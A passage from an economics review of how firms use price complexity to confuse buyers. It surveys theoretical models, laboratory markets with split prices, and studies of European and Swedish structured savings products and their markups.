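Sellers can also offer long menus without trying to confuse buyers. Lahr, Niemeyer and Pycia (2026), in *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing*, consider a monopolist whose products differ in several attributes, such as the memory and processors of a rented computer. Offering slightly different versions lets the seller charge buyers according to their tastes. For a typical mix of buyers, the most profitable menu is infinite if extra versions cost nothing to offer or compare, and it grows without limit as those costs fall. Amazon's cloud-computing service offered one type of machine in 2006 and now lists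 more than 1,300 in one American region.

Buyers in this model all agree on which version is best, so most of the variety is inefficient and exists only because the seller has monopoly power. Such a menu would be neither obfuscation nor useful complexity, so the number of products on sale is weak evidence for either. Lahr and colleagues expect AI tools to make large menus easier to design and compare.

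### Hiding quality instead of price

In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, the buyer knows exactly what she is paying but cannot be sure of the product's quality. A good product may be complex in this model, and a bad one simple. Suppose a check of quality gives the right answer four times out of five. If the buyer would accept the product without checking, a check would lead her to reject a good product one time in five, so its designer makes it hard to check. If she would refuse without checking, a check gives a bad product a one-in-five chance of being sold instead of none, so its designer makes it easy to check.

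In both situations the designers of good and bad products make the same choice, so the buyer learns nothing from it. The unravelling argument fails here because the seller of a good product has no reliable way to prove its quality. Asriyan and colleagues show that every product would be good and simple if simplicity let the buyer learn the quality exactly and for free.

Competition leads to better and simpler products in this model because buyers are more willing to turn a product down when they can easily find another designer. Carlin's result differs because in his model one firm's complexity obscures every price in the market, whereas here a designer's complexity affects only what the buyer learns about that designer's own product.

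If a few designers are trustworthy, meaning they want only what the buyer wants, the others make bad products more often and average quality does not change. Quality improves only when there are so many trustworthy designers that the others are already making nothing but bad products.

### Buyers who avoid what they can't compare

All these sellers depend on buyers who tolerate complexity. Gaudeul and Sugden imagine a driver who comes off the ferry at Dover and sees three filling stations. One charges £1.05 per litre, and the others charge £4.75 and £4.76 per gallon. She can't convert gallons to litres, but she can see that £4.75 is less than £4.76, so she goes to the £4.75 station.

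Her rule is more sensible than it looks, because if the three prices were drawn at random between 0 and 100, the price per litre would average 50 and the lower of the two prices per gallon about 33. Here, too, the lower price per gallon, £4.75, is the cheapest of the three, at about £1.04 per litre.

If enough buyers consider only the offers in the most common format, a firm that leaves that format loses its customers. Offers in the same format are easy to compare, so the remaining firms undercut one another until price equals cost. Gaudeul and Sugden call such a format a common standard and argue that some arise without regulation. For example, most mid-range hotels charge for minibar drinks but not for toiletries.

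The same market has a bad equilibrium in which every firm describes its price in its own way. Buyers then rely on rough estimates, and prices stay above cost. Each firm keeps choosing its format at random, so no single firm can create a common standard by copying another.

After retailers had charged $40 for shipping, Pricewatch required them all to offer standard ground shipping and capped what they could charge for it. It also added a column for shipping costs and warned customers about firms that left it blank. Many firms then charged and displayed exactly the maximum, which made product prices comparable again.

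The good equilibrium depends on which shortcut buyers take. Another natural shortcut is to rule out £4.76, because another offer clearly beats it, and then guess between the remaining two. If all three stations really charged the same, this rule would send half the drivers to the station with the unusual format and a quarter to each of the others, so firms would profit from using a different format. Gaudeul and Sugden also assume that fixed costs are too large for a firm to cover by selling only to the few customers it confuses. That assumption seems doubtful for a bank, which can add another product to those its branches already sell.

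Edwards makes the simpler assumption that some confused buyers choose whichever offer is less complex. If half of them do, complexity disappears from Carlin's worked example. If only a quarter do, the formulas in Edwards give an average price of 37.5 instead of 50, and firms choose simple pricing three times out of four.

Education can undo this. Suppose half the confused buyers avoid complexity, and lessons help ten of the 20 people who are confused even by simple prices but don't help people who get lost when one or both firms are complex. Firms then earn so little in a simple market that confusing people becomes worthwhile again. They choose complexity one time in five, and the average price rises from 20 to 28. For the same reason, if simple prices confuse nobody, complexity never disappears completely as long as some confused buyers still choose at random.

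If firms fix their complexity before their prices, the simpler firm charges more because it can count on the buyers who dislike complexity. Those buyers pay the highest price in the market, but they lower prices for everyone else by discouraging complexity.

There is decent evidence that people dislike complexity. Edwards cites experiments in which participants offered less for complicated lotteries regardless of the risk, and a retail experiment in which shoppers avoided complex promotions and associated them with higher prices. Lahr and colleagues cite recent work by Gabaix (2026), in which buyers' dread of choosing wrongly may lead to simpler prices.

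But savers still bought Jayanne 4, perhaps because a complex product can seem simple, especially when somebody at the branch explains it. Edwards (2017) extends his model to let firms advertise a complicated price as a simple one. Buyers who avoid complexity then choose the offer that looks simplest, so their caution no longer protects them.

The models disagree most about competition and about help for buyers, so evidence on either could help to tell them apart.

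| Model | More competition | Help for buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Carlin | More complexity; prices may rise or fall | Lower prices, but the same complexity if confusion falls proportionally |
| Gabaix and Laibson | Cheaper basic product; fee stays hidden | Buyers avoid the fee but stay with the same firm |
| Ellison and Wolitzky | Rivals still obfuscate | More obfuscation offsets part of the gain from easier search |
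| Carlin and Manso | Less obfuscation | Faster learning first increases obfuscation, then reduces it |
| Oehmke and Zawadowski | More products make each one too simple | More time makes products too complex |
| Asriyan and colleagues | Simpler and better products | Free and exact checks leave only good, simple products |
| Gaudeul and Sugden | Price equals cost if firms share a format | Favouring comparable offers sustains a shared format |
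| Edwards | Firms compete to be simple as well as cheap | Can bring complexity back |

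## Laboratory markets in which sellers choose complexity

The data on S&P 500 funds could not show whether complexity caused the high fees. In a laboratory, an experimenter can hold the product fixed and vary only how complex sellers may make its price. She also sets the sellers' costs, so she can observe the markup instead of estimating it. She can also make the extra complexity worthless to buyers, which rules out any benefit to them as an explanation for the results.

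Beckett ran markets of this kind with students at Gettysburg College between 2015 and 2019. In the main experiment, 216 students traded in groups of two sellers and two buyers. An object cost its seller 100 tokens and was worth 800 to any buyer. Depending on the treatment, sellers stated their price as a single number or split it into up to 8 or 16 parts. Buyers saw only the parts and had about a minute to add them up. After each of the 12 rounds, everyone saw both sellers' totals, and the computer moved participants to new roles and markets.

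The parts had no meaning of their own, so the competitive benchmark predicts a price of 100 to 102 tokens in all three treatments. In the table, a mistake is a purchase from the more expensive seller.

| | One price | 8 parts | 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average asking price | 180.8 | 266.1 | 292.5 |
| Average price paid | 159.4 | 236.4 | 271.9 |
| Buyer mistakes | 1.2% | 12.3% | 17.8% |

As the number of parts rose from one to 16, asking prices increased by 62 per cent and prices paid by 71 per cent. The markup on each sale nearly tripled, from 59 tokens to 172. Most of the increase came between one part and eight. When Beckett treated each session as a single observation, the most cautious test, the rise in prices from eight parts to 16 was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, although the rise in mistakes was.

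The mistakes themselves explain little of the price increase, because buyers paid only slightly more than the lower of the two asking prices. A buyer who always added correctly would still have paid far more in a 16-part market, as informed buyers do in Carlin's model.

Practice didn't close the gap either. Over the 12 rounds, asking prices fell by about 100 tokens in single-price markets but by only 76 in 16-part markets. Buyers showed no clear sign of learning, though sellers may have become better at confusing them as fast as they learned.

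Prices also stayed high for a while after sellers moved to a simpler market. Each group went through all three treatments, and sellers coming from a 16-part market initially charged an average of 268 tokens in the single-price market, compared with 220 for those coming from an eight-part market. Beckett therefore measured prices only in the first treatment of each session.

### Why sellers stop undercutting

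To find out why prices stayed so high, Beckett estimated from the data how likely a buyer was to choose each seller, given the price and complexity of both offers. Beckett then calculated a seller's most profitable response to any offer by her rival.

Suppose the rival asks 101 tokens in the simplest form. In a single-price market, the seller can do no better than match him. In a 16-part market, her best reply is to ask 115 and make the price as complex as she can. If she matched him, she would sell to one of the two buyers on average and earn one token. At 115 she earns 15 tokens on each sale, so she earns more on average if each buyer has more than a one in 30 chance of choosing her by mistake. Buyers in these markets chose wrongly more than one time in six, and more often when the two prices were close.

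If a rival's price is already high and complex, a seller's best reply is a lower, simpler price. Prices therefore cycle and never settle near cost. This resembles Carlin's model, although Beckett did not look for an equilibrium in which sellers choose prices at random.

In Carlin's model, confused buyers choose at random whatever the price, so a firm that gives up on informed buyers may as well charge the maximum. In the laboratory the maximum was 800, but the best reply was only 115, because buyers notice large differences. Beckett estimates that a mistake becomes 1.9 percentage points more likely when the gap is ten tokens narrower. A buyer who can't add 16 numbers in a minute can probably still tell 150 from 600, which limits how much a seller can gain from confusing her.

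Sellers who set higher prices also tended to make them more complex, as Carlin predicts. Beckett measured complexity by how much the parts of a price varied. A price of 360 split into eight parts of 45 scores zero, and the same price split into 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 gets the highest score. The correlation between price and complexity was 0.39 with eight parts and 0.25 with 16. Beckett takes this as a sign that sellers understood how complexity affects buyers.

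Some of this may be arithmetic, because sellers could press a button that split their total at random, and a small total split into 16 whole numbers tends to contain more repeats than a large one. (Sixteen different whole numbers add up to at least 136, so a seller asking 115 could not quite have reached the maximum.) Carlin's model also implies that low-price sellers keep their prices as simple as possible, but most sellers in the experiment used nearly all the complexity available, perhaps because the button made it easy.

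### Four sellers instead of two

In a second experiment, with 192 participants, Beckett also varied the number of sellers. Each cell of the table gives the average price paid, followed by the rate of mistakes.

| | One price | 16 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 205.7; 5.6% | 348.4; 14.4% |
| Four sellers | 126.0; 14.6% | 164.5; 27.8% |

Complexity raised the price paid by 69 per cent with two sellers and by 31 per cent with four. (The study's summary gives the second figure as 38 per cent, but 38 is the price difference in tokens.) The experiment was too small to show that complexity matters less when there are more sellers, since the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. But having more sellers clearly lowered prices. Four sellers with complex prices were no more expensive than two with simple ones, so adding two sellers helped buyers about as much as banning complex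 pricing.

Carlin says only that prices may rise when more sellers enter, so the fall in prices does not contradict him. The increase in mistakes is harder to reconcile with his model. Across both price formats, mistakes rose from 9.9 per cent of purchases with two sellers to 20.1 per cent with four.

If confused buyers chose at random, the mistakes in the 16-part markets would mean that about 29 per cent of buyers were confused when there were two sellers and 37 per cent when there were four. In Varian's model, the average price would then be roughly 300 tokens with two sellers and 360 with four. The actual price with two sellers was 348, not far from the model's figure, but with four sellers it was less than half the model's figure.

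Buyers who miss the cheapest of four offers probably choose one that costs nearly the same. Even when each offer had a single price, with nothing to add up, buyers with four sellers missed the cheapest offer one time in seven. Many of those prices were close to 100 tokens, and 550 tokens were worth one dollar, so some buyers may not have bothered to look for a difference of a fraction of a cent. The rate of mistakes is therefore a poor measure of how much complexity costs buyers.

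### Human buyers and robot buyers

Kalayci (2011), in *Essays in Behavioral Industrial Organization*, reports an experiment with Jan Potters that replaces the human buyers with a computer. This rules out explanations for high laboratory prices that don't involve confused buyers. For example, sellers might use complexity to signal to one another to keep prices up, or they might be too busy designing their offers to price them properly.

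In a laboratory market at Tilburg University, two sellers offered goods of different quality. Each could describe the quality with one number or spread it over up to five attributes. To value a good, a buyer had to multiply each attribute by its weight, add up the results and subtract the price. She had 15 seconds to do this for both goods. In one example, good A had attributes of 0, 4, 4, 11 and 36, with weights falling from five to one, and a price of 50. Good B had a single attribute of 73 and a price of 45. Good A was the better buy, because it was worth 36 points after subtracting the price and good B was worth 28.

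Human buyers made the wrong choice about 30 per cent of the time. These mistakes left their earnings only about 6 per cent below what the best choices would have earned, but also gave sellers a reason to charge everyone more. Prices rose with the number of attributes. When a computer that never made mistakes did the buying, the number of attributes had no effect on prices, and sellers earned about 12 points less per round. Since sellers facing the computer could still signal to each other or be distracted, buyers' confusion best explains the difference.

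The seller of the worse good has more to gain from confusing buyers. *Consumer confusion, obfuscation and price regulation* (Gu and Wenzel, 2017) derives a similar result for firms with different costs. The high-cost firm always obfuscates as much as it can, while the low-cost firm stops once its advantage is large enough. Sellers in Tilburg followed this pattern only weakly. Those with the better good were about six percentage points less likely to use more than one attribute, and the size of their advantage had no detectable effect.

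A second experiment by Kalayci, with 80 students in Melbourne, tested Carlin's model of prices more directly. Two sellers offered identical goods to three buyers, and each chose to divide its price into one, two or three fees. The second fee counted double and the third triple. Buyers had ten seconds to decide.

In Carlin's model with two firms, a firm chooses high complexity whenever its price is in the upper half of the distribution. The more expensive firm should therefore choose high complexity 75 per cent of the time and the cheaper one 25 per cent. In Melbourne, the more expensive seller used three fees 32 per cent of the time and the cheaper one 12 per cent. The ratio is about right, but both used much less complexity than the model predicts, and the gap between them narrowed as sellers gained experience. *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets* reports a stronger link between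 price and complexity when simulated buyers followed Carlin's rule, so the weak point of the theory is probably its account of buyers.

Other participants in Melbourne had 45 seconds instead of ten. Their mistakes fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent, and the link between high prices and three fees disappeared. Yet prices did not fall, averaging 22.7 points compared with 22.0 when buyers were rushed. Sellers may not have realised how accurate buyers had become, and even a few remaining mistakes gave them some reason to keep prices up. With only four separate groups in each treatment, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that helping buyers choose well may not lower prices, at least at first.

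*Putting on a tight leash and levelling playing field* (Gu and Wenzel, 2015) is a laboratory study of how a consumer-protection policy, and policies that put firms on a more equal footing, affect sellers' incentive to obfuscate.

### A first look at β

Kalayci's data also bear on β, which measures how much one firm's complexity adds to another's in Chioveanu's model. In Tilburg, mistakes jumped as soon as one seller used more than one attribute and then hardly rose further. In Melbourne, the fitted equation for the ten-second markets implies that one seller's move from one fee to two multiplies the odds of a mistake by about 3.6. If the rival then does the same, the odds are multiplied again by only about 1.4.

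Both results suggest that β is below 1. In Chioveanu's model, this is the bad case for buyers, because industry profit approaches its maximum as more firms enter. But when Kalayci compared markets with two and three sellers, prices were lower and buyers were better off with three, and each seller used no more complexity than with two. Beckett's markets with four sellers also suggest that prices fall when there are more sellers.

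The most likely reason is again that confused buyers still notice large price differences. A model that allowed for this would probably give competition a larger role. But none of these experiments had more than four sellers, while a saver comparing funds may face dozens.

### Do buyers avoid what they can't follow?

In Beckett's markets, the more expensive offers were on average more complex, so avoiding complicated prices would have been a reasonable rule for buyers. Laboratory buyers don't seem to avoid them reliably, and sometimes they favor them.

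In another of Kalayci's experiments, participants chose a loan and then how to repay it. The largest loans came with unfavourable repayment terms. Making those terms complex attracted more people to these loans, even when the other loans had simple terms. This is probably because the loan amount was still easy to see, so people who could not work out the cost chose by the amount alone. Jayanne 4 also had one feature that was easy to see, the return of the saver's capital.

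The results were more mixed in an experiment by Stefania Sitzia and Daniel Zizzo, in which a single seller offered simple or complex lotteries. Complexity had no significant effect on prices, as Gu and Wenzel note. But buyers bought more of the complex lotteries, according to Kalayci, so they were open to exploitation even though sellers did not raise their prices. In the experiments that Edwards cites, however, people offered less for complicated lotteries. Whether complexity puts buyers off may depend on whether it hides the attractive part of an offer or the cost.

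Jin, Luca and Martin, whose study of silent senders found that receivers were not suspicious enough, also ran an experiment called *Complex Disclosure*. Its main finding, according to Beckett, is that people make systematic mistakes in assessing complex disclosures even in a very simple setting, so obfuscation can be profitable. This experiment is closer to the problem of structured products than the study of silence is, because the bank that sold Jayanne 4 published the entire formula.

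### Trades that never happen

In Beckett's markets, complexity mostly moved money from buyers to sellers. Every purchase created a gain of 700 tokens, and buyers could not lose by making one. Carlin and Kogan (2010), in *Trading Complex Assets*, studied trade in which people could turn down a good deal because they weren't sure what the asset was worth. The experimenters set the complexity themselves, so the results show how it affects trade, not what incentive anyone has to create it.

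Seventy students at the University of Texas saw the prices of four baskets of securities and had three minutes to deduce the value of one security. In a simple version of such a puzzle, if a basket with securities A and D is priced at 30 and a basket with only A at 10, D must be worth 20. The complex puzzles took more work but always had an exact answer. Each student then bargained with an anonymous partner. The security was always worth more to the buyer than to the seller, by up to 20 units, so every pair could gain from trading.

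Students found the right value 72 per cent of the time with simple puzzles and 31 per cent of the time with complex ones. With complex puzzles, pairs also captured less of the possible gains from trade (73 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for simple ones), and prices were 38 per cent more volatile.

Carlin and Kogan found that complexity not only led to wrong estimates but also made bids much less responsive to a given estimate of the value, presumably because traders did not trust their own calculations. Having three rounds of bidding instead of one raised the share of the gains that pairs captured from 73 to 84 per cent with simple puzzles, but only from 72 to 73 per cent with complex ones.

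If a cautious saver keeps her money in cash because she can't value any of the products on offer, no seller earns a markup from her, but she loses what a fair product would have given her. Many models of obfuscation leave out this kind of loss.

### Students, small stakes and strangers

The participants in these experiments were students, and those at Gettysburg were about 20 years old and scored better on numeracy than the groups for which the tests were developed. Ordinary savers might therefore do worse, although this is less certain because Beckett found no significant relation between numeracy and mistakes.

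Small stakes probably have the opposite effect. The extra 112 tokens buyers paid in 16-part markets were worth about 20 cents, and people investing their savings have more reason to take care. But taking care, which is enough to add up 16 numbers, would not reveal the markup on Jayanne 4. Laboratory buyers also saw the other seller's price after every round, whereas the buyer of a structured product may never find out what a rival product would have paid.

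Sellers in these markets had no reputation to protect, because the computer kept matching them with new people. A bank that expects to see its customers again might be more careful. But repeated dealing can also help sellers. Beckett mentions earlier two-seller experiments in which participants met in many markets and kept prices relatively high.

The buyers also had no advisers. An adviser could eliminate the confusion by doing the sums for a customer, or could collect a commission for recommending the expensive product. Because high-street banks sell structured products through their own staff, this is probably the most serious difference between the experiments and sales in bank branches.

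Evidence from outside the laboratory concerns buyers more than sellers. Beckett cites a field experiment by Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues in which consumers were more likely to choose a plainly inferior financial product when its price was split into several parts. The experiment supports the finding that split prices cause mistakes, but it doesn't test whether real firms split prices to cause them.

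## Structured products sold to European households, 2002 to 2010

Célérier and Vallée obtained data on 53,541 structured products that more than 400 distributors sold in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010. Together these products raised about 1.45 trillion euros. Each was typically on sale for four to eight weeks and ran for a fixed term, which averaged 4.2 years. The researchers left out small standardised certificates, which are popular mainly in Germany. Banks issued 825,063 of those over the same period, but sold only about 20,000 euros of each.

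### Scoring a formula

Célérier and Vallée measured complexity using descriptions from a commercial data provider, which had rewritten every payoff formula in English by one consistent method. Prospectus length would be a poor measure because prospectuses vary in language and style. A program counted three things in each description: the features, or distinct types of clause, such as a cap or an average; the scenarios, which it found by looking for words such as "if" and "otherwise"; and the characters.

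Unigarant, a plain German product from 2002, ran for five and a half years. Its only feature was a share in any rise of the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large euro-area companies.

Fixeo, which Crédit Agricole sold in 2010, followed the same index, and its payout depended on three conditions. If the index stood at or above its starting level after 18 months, the product ended and paid 112 euros for every 100 invested. Otherwise it ran for three years, then paid 124 euros if the index had regained its starting level, or 100 if the index was lower but still at 60 per cent of that level or more. Below 60 per cent, the saver's loss matched the index's percentage fall. A saver would therefore receive 100 euros if the index ended at 60 per cent of its starting level, but 59 if it ended at 59 per cent.

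| | Unigarant | Fixeo | Average product | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Scenarios | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 16 |
| Characters | 226 | 636 | 510 | 2,124 |

These scores are crude. A cap, which most savers could understand, adds as much to the feature count as a clause about the worst of four indices. The scenario count misses averaging, because describing an average doesn't require an "if". But the three scores correlate fairly well, at between 0.5 and 0.7.

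They also don't account for the brochure, which could make a product seem more or less complex than its formula. Almost every French product of the period had a name that suggested transformation, balance, a journey or a resource. The names included Elixir, Protein and Yeti.

Average complexity rose by more than 15 per cent between 2002 and 2010, which amounts to only about a third of a feature per product. It barely fell during the financial crisis. Célérier and Vallée allowed for changes in the mix of countries, distributors, terms and underlying assets, so the rise doesn't come from faster growth in one complicated part of the market. Simple products became rarer, and banks seem to have added clauses to formulas they already used.

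### High returns when interest rates were low

Brochures for these products usually emphasise the headline rate, which is the yearly return in the best possible scenario. Fixeo's was 8 per cent, since it paid 12 per cent after a year and a half or 24 per cent after three years. With compounding, those returns are about 7.8 and 7.4 per cent a year respectively. Commerzbank put the headline rate in the name of a 2009 product, 6.2% Reverse Exchangeable Total, on which savers could lose their whole investment.

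Célérier and Vallée could calculate a headline rate for 26,352 products. These rates averaged 8.2 per cent, while the five-year market interest rate averaged 3.7 per cent. They compared countries with different currencies, and so different interest rates, in the same quarter. Where the market rate was one percentage point lower, headline rates were only about 0.36 points lower, so banks offset nearly two thirds of the difference. By this estimate, a bank that advertised 8 per cent at a market rate of 4 per cent would advertise about 7.3 per cent at a market rate of 2 per cent.

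Products were also more complex where interest rates were low, especially if savers there had been used to high rates before the euro. A fall of one percentage point in interest rates was associated with an estimated increase of about 0.23 features per product in Italy, where the five-year rate had averaged 11 per cent in the early 1990s, but only 0.06 in Germany, where it had averaged 6.8 per cent.

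Célérier and Vallée explain this with a theory by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, in which buyers focus too much on whatever stands out and judge differences in proportion. A return of 7.3 per cent when the market rate is 2 stands out more than a return of 8 per cent when the market rate is 4, because it is more than three and a half times the market rate rather than twice. Banks therefore gain most from a high headline rate when interest rates are low. A bank can fund a high headline rate by adding a condition that makes the saver less likely to receive it, or a clause that exposes the saver to heavy losses. Each extra feature was associated with a headline rate 0.29 percentage points higher. Products on which savers could lose their whole investment reached 23 per cent of sales by value in 2009.

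Célérier and Vallée argue that only catering of this kind fits the pattern in low-rate periods, but this seems too strong, because low rates also make guarantees more expensive. To promise 100 euros in five years, a bank has to set aside about 82 euros today if the interest rate is 4 per cent, which leaves 18 for the options that give the saver a share in the market's rise. At 2 per cent, it has to set aside almost 91 and has only 9 left. Even an honest bank would then have to cap the gains, average them or drop the guarantee, and most of these changes would raise the complexity score. But an honest bank would have no particular reason to keep the best-case return so high.

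### What an extra clause cost the saver

Célérier and Vallée estimated markups by pricing 141 products linked to the Euro Stoxx 50. They included all 102 such products issued in July 2009 and a random sample of 39 from October 2010. By using products linked to a single index, they avoided having to assume how several indices move together. Options on the Euro Stoxx 50 also trade daily in large volumes.

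They first used option prices to infer how much the market expected the index to swing at each level and date. They then simulated many paths for the index, used the product's formula to calculate the payments on each path, discounted them to the day of issue, and averaged the results. This average is their estimate of the product's fair value, or the cost of hedging it.

The average markup was 0.76 per cent a year, or 3.8 per cent over a five-year product. Disclosed fees brought the total to 1.4 per cent a year. If the 0.76 per cent markup applied across the market, banks would have earned about 6 billion euros a year, excluding disclosed fees, on the 770 billion euros that Europeans had in structured products in 2012.

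Each additional feature was associated with a yearly markup 0.34 percentage points higher, which is 45 per cent of the average markup. On 10,000 euros over five years, that comes to about 170 euros. The other two complexity scores gave similar results, and products that could lose the buyer's entire investment had yearly markups 0.78 points higher. Disclosed fees did not rise with complexity, so comparing them would not have shown savers that the more complex product cost more.

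Célérier and Vallée had data on the final payments of several thousand products that paid no coupons before maturity. These products earned 2 per cent a year before disclosed fees, 1.7 percentage points less than a risk-free investment over the same term. In their regression table, each extra feature was associated with a yearly return 0.40 points lower, close to the difference in markup, although the figure is 0.58 in the accompanying text.

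This is weaker evidence than the markups, because it depends on how markets happened to move. A clause tied to the worst index in a basket does badly in a crash even if the bank priced it fairly. The comparison also leaves out coupon products, the ones with headline rates, because the data did not record which coupons the banks paid.

### Would hedging costs explain it?

The pricing sample is small, about one product in 380, and comes from two months soon after the worst of the financial crisis. With so few products, the extra markup per feature could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.57 points. The sample is fairly strong evidence that products with more features had higher markups, at least for this index at this time, but it gives only a rough estimate of the difference.

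The most important option prices were also the hardest to observe. Célérier and Vallée used exchange prices, but banks often traded options with terms beyond 18 months privately. According to practitioners, the private prices were typically better for the banks, so the true markups may have been higher. Célérier and Vallée also warn that the result for products with a risk of total loss depends on the price of insurance against very large falls, which is difficult to estimate.

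A saver who buys a bank's bond or deposit is lending to the bank, and in 2009 such funding was valuable to banks. The estimated markup was negative for 27 products because the calculation left out the value of this cheap funding. When Célérier and Vallée included it, only two markups remained negative. Their comparison of simple and complex products does account for whether a product funds the bank.

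The estimates also leave out the continuing cost of hedging. If the index is near its starting level just before the end of Fixeo's third year, a tiny move decides whether the bank owes 100 or 124, so the bank may have to trade heavily to stay protected. Whatever it charges to cover that trading isn't profit. But for hedging to explain the whole result, each extra feature would have to cost banks a third of a per cent of the sum invested every year, which seems a lot for an index with such heavily traded options.

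Banks also chose complexity and markup together, as firms do in Carlin's model. Célérier and Vallée compared products from the same distributor, so the link between complexity and markup isn't simply due to more expensive banks also tending to sell more complex products. Differences between customers could still explain it, if a bank sells complex products mainly to people who would have overpaid for simple ones too.

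In an October 2015 draft of their study, Célérier and Vallée reported that each additional feature made a clause with a risk of total loss 12 per cent more likely. By June 2016 the figure had fallen to 2.5 per cent, perhaps because the later count of features excluded the risky clauses themselves. The estimated effect on headline rates changed little, from 0.32 points to 0.29.

The journal version, *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (Celerier and Vallee, 2017), still reports that more complex products were more profitable, but its abstract no longer mentions poor performance or low-income customers. The working paper suggested that banks used complexity strategically, while the journal abstract calls it "a by-product" of catering to savers in search of yield.

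### Savings banks and their customers

European savings banks serve mainly rural, low-income and middle-income households. Their products had on average 0.24 more features and 0.47 more scenarios than those of commercial banks. If complexity served people with unusual needs, one would expect to find it mostly in products sold to wealthy clients with complicated finances.

However, private banks, which serve wealthy clients, also sold products with 0.20 more features on average than those of commercial banks. They may have been tailoring products to individual clients, but a count of features can't distinguish useful features from ones that only confuse. Célérier and Vallée also did not control for country in this comparison. Savings banks are more important in some countries than in others, so part of the difference between types of bank may reflect differences between countries.

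A better clue is that banks with more debt, and banks that held more Greek government bonds, sold more complex products. A saver's need for an averaging clause seems unlikely to depend on how many Greek bonds her bank owns. A bank that takes risks in search of profit may well also do so when it designs products.

### A flattering number or an unreadable formula

Offering savers a higher yield is a different motive for complexity from making products hard to compare. In Carlin's model, a firm gains because buyers can't tell which offer is cheaper. A bank that advertises 8 per cent wants savers to compare it with the 4 per cent they could get elsewhere. The extra clauses allow the bank to offer 8 per cent, and any difficulty in reading them may be a side effect.

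Vokata, who also studies the design of these products, describes a practice she calls "headline enhancement". A product protects the saver unless the share price is below a certain level on the final day. The issuer weakens the protection so that it also disappears if the price falls below that level on any earlier day, and the saver then bears the whole fall. The issuer saves money by offering weaker protection, so it can advertise a more attractive return, 18 per cent in her example.

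The formula is barely longer than before. A saver who understood the change might accept it as a fair exchange or refuse it. The issuer profits only if the saver gives too much weight to the 18 per cent or too little to the lost protection.

Catering and obfuscation overlap in practice, because a high headline rate would have little special appeal if every saver could see how likely the best case was. Célérier and Vallée draw on a model by Roman Inderst and Martin Obradovits in which firms that can hide a drawback compete on the headline number and neglect quality. These firms return part of the hidden revenue to customers through a better headline number and keep the rest. This resembles the subsidised bank accounts described by Gabaix and Laibson, except that here competition doesn't remove all the profit.

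The pricing data give this some support. A headline rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a yearly markup 0.21 points higher. But only 78 products had both figures, and the link is statistically weak.

A clean test would compare products with identical payments that differ only in how the bank presents them. Vokata points out that real headline rates vary for many other reasons, including market conditions and the fair value of the product. The European data also cannot rule out Asriyan and colleagues' explanation, in which buyers are fully rational, because the data record what banks sold and not what savers believed.

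How well a remedy works depends on the banks' motive. If banks add clauses to block comparison, publishing the markup should remove much of the benefit to them. It would help less against catering, because a saver drawn to 8 per cent may give a stated markup as little attention as participants in Choi, Laibson and Madrian's experiment gave fund fees.

### Cautious households in Sweden

In *Interview with Claire Celerier, winner of the 2024 Best Young Researcher* (Institut Louis Bachelier, 2024), Célérier says the 2017 study asked whether structured products benefit households. The answer depends on what households would otherwise have done with the money, so knowing the markup is not enough. Swedish records make it possible to find out because they listed each resident's exact investments.

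Celerier, Calvet and colleagues followed about 3 million Swedish households as banks introduced guaranteed products between 2002 and 2007. Around 430,000 of these households bought at least one of the 1,510 products on offer.

A typical product cost 111 kronor and guaranteed repayment of 100. It also paid 110 per cent of any rise in the main Swedish share index, measured using the average of 13 monthly readings at the end of the term. If the averaged rise was 40 per cent, the saver received 144 kronor, a gain of about 30 per cent. Because the guarantee did not cover the full price, the saver needed an averaged rise of 10 per cent to break even.

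The average markup on these products, including disclosed fees, was 1.6 per cent a year, compared with 2.1 per cent for Swedish equity funds. After these costs, savers could expect to earn 2.6 percentage points a year more than on a safe investment, compared with 3.3 points for the funds. Someone who moved 100,000 kronor from a deposit into one of these products could therefore expect to earn 2,600 kronor a year more, after the bank's markup of 1,600 kronor.

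Celerier and colleagues measured a household's market risk as the fraction of the equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares, that its savings were expected to earn after fees. The largest changes came among the most cautious quarter of households that already owned some shares or funds. In a 2020 draft, they report that this group started at 2 per cent of the premium. By 2007 the figure had risen by 13 percentage points among those who bought guaranteed products and by 6 points among those who did not.

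Households that chose these products may have been about to take more risk anyway. Celerier and colleagues therefore used changes in what each bank was selling, such as those caused by a marketing campaign. They measured how heavily a bank sold guaranteed products to a random half of households and used this to predict purchases by the other half. In the 2020 draft, each additional percentage point of wealth in guaranteed products raised a household's share of the premium by 0.69 points. By 2021 they had revised this to 0.43 for all households with risky investments and 0.55 for the most cautious quarter.

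The revised estimate of 0.43 is easier to believe than the earlier 0.69. A guaranteed product earned 44 per cent of the equity premium on average, so a household that moved one point of its wealth from cash into such a product would raise its risky share by 0.44 points. An estimate of 0.43 suggests that nearly all the money came from cash rather than shares. For the estimate to be 0.69, households must also have bought other risky investments. But both estimates are imprecise, and the 0.43 is only weakly significant.

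Celerier and colleagues then looked for household preferences or beliefs that could explain these purchases. Standard preferences could not, because in that model introducing guaranteed products did not increase risk-taking. The data fit households that dislike losses much more than they like gains and judge each investment on its own, or households that are too pessimistic about shares. In both models, a cautious household gained the equivalent of nearly $13,000 over its lifetime and kept between 42 and 52 per cent of the total benefit, while the bank took the rest.

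The gain is smaller if the way these households enjoy money is more ordinary than the way they choose investments, but it remains sizeable for everyone except those already willing to take risk. Before the study appeared in a journal in 2023, Celerier and colleagues narrowed their abstract's final claim from economic well-being to average portfolio returns.

In an earlier draft, Calvet, Célérier, Sodini and Vallée found the strongest effects among households with lower wealth and lower IQ scores. In their model, fear of losses could explain the facts but misperception of the products' design could not, even though the pattern across households might suggest that buyers were confused.

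The Swedish study provides good support for guarantees but fairly weak support for complexity. Under the European scoring method, the typical Swedish formula would presumably have two features, a share in the index's rise and an average. Nothing in the study suggests that households gained more from products with additional features. The study also covers only products that protected the saver's capital, whereas savers could lose all of their capital in Fixeo. A cautious saver who moved from a deposit into Fixeo would also take more risk, but without the protection that made the Swedish products attractive.

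The two studies also measure returns differently. The Swedish estimates are expected returns, based on an assumed return on shares. The European figure of 2 per cent a year is what savers actually received, in years that included a crash. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that Swedish banks treated their customers better.

### Sales after interest rates rose

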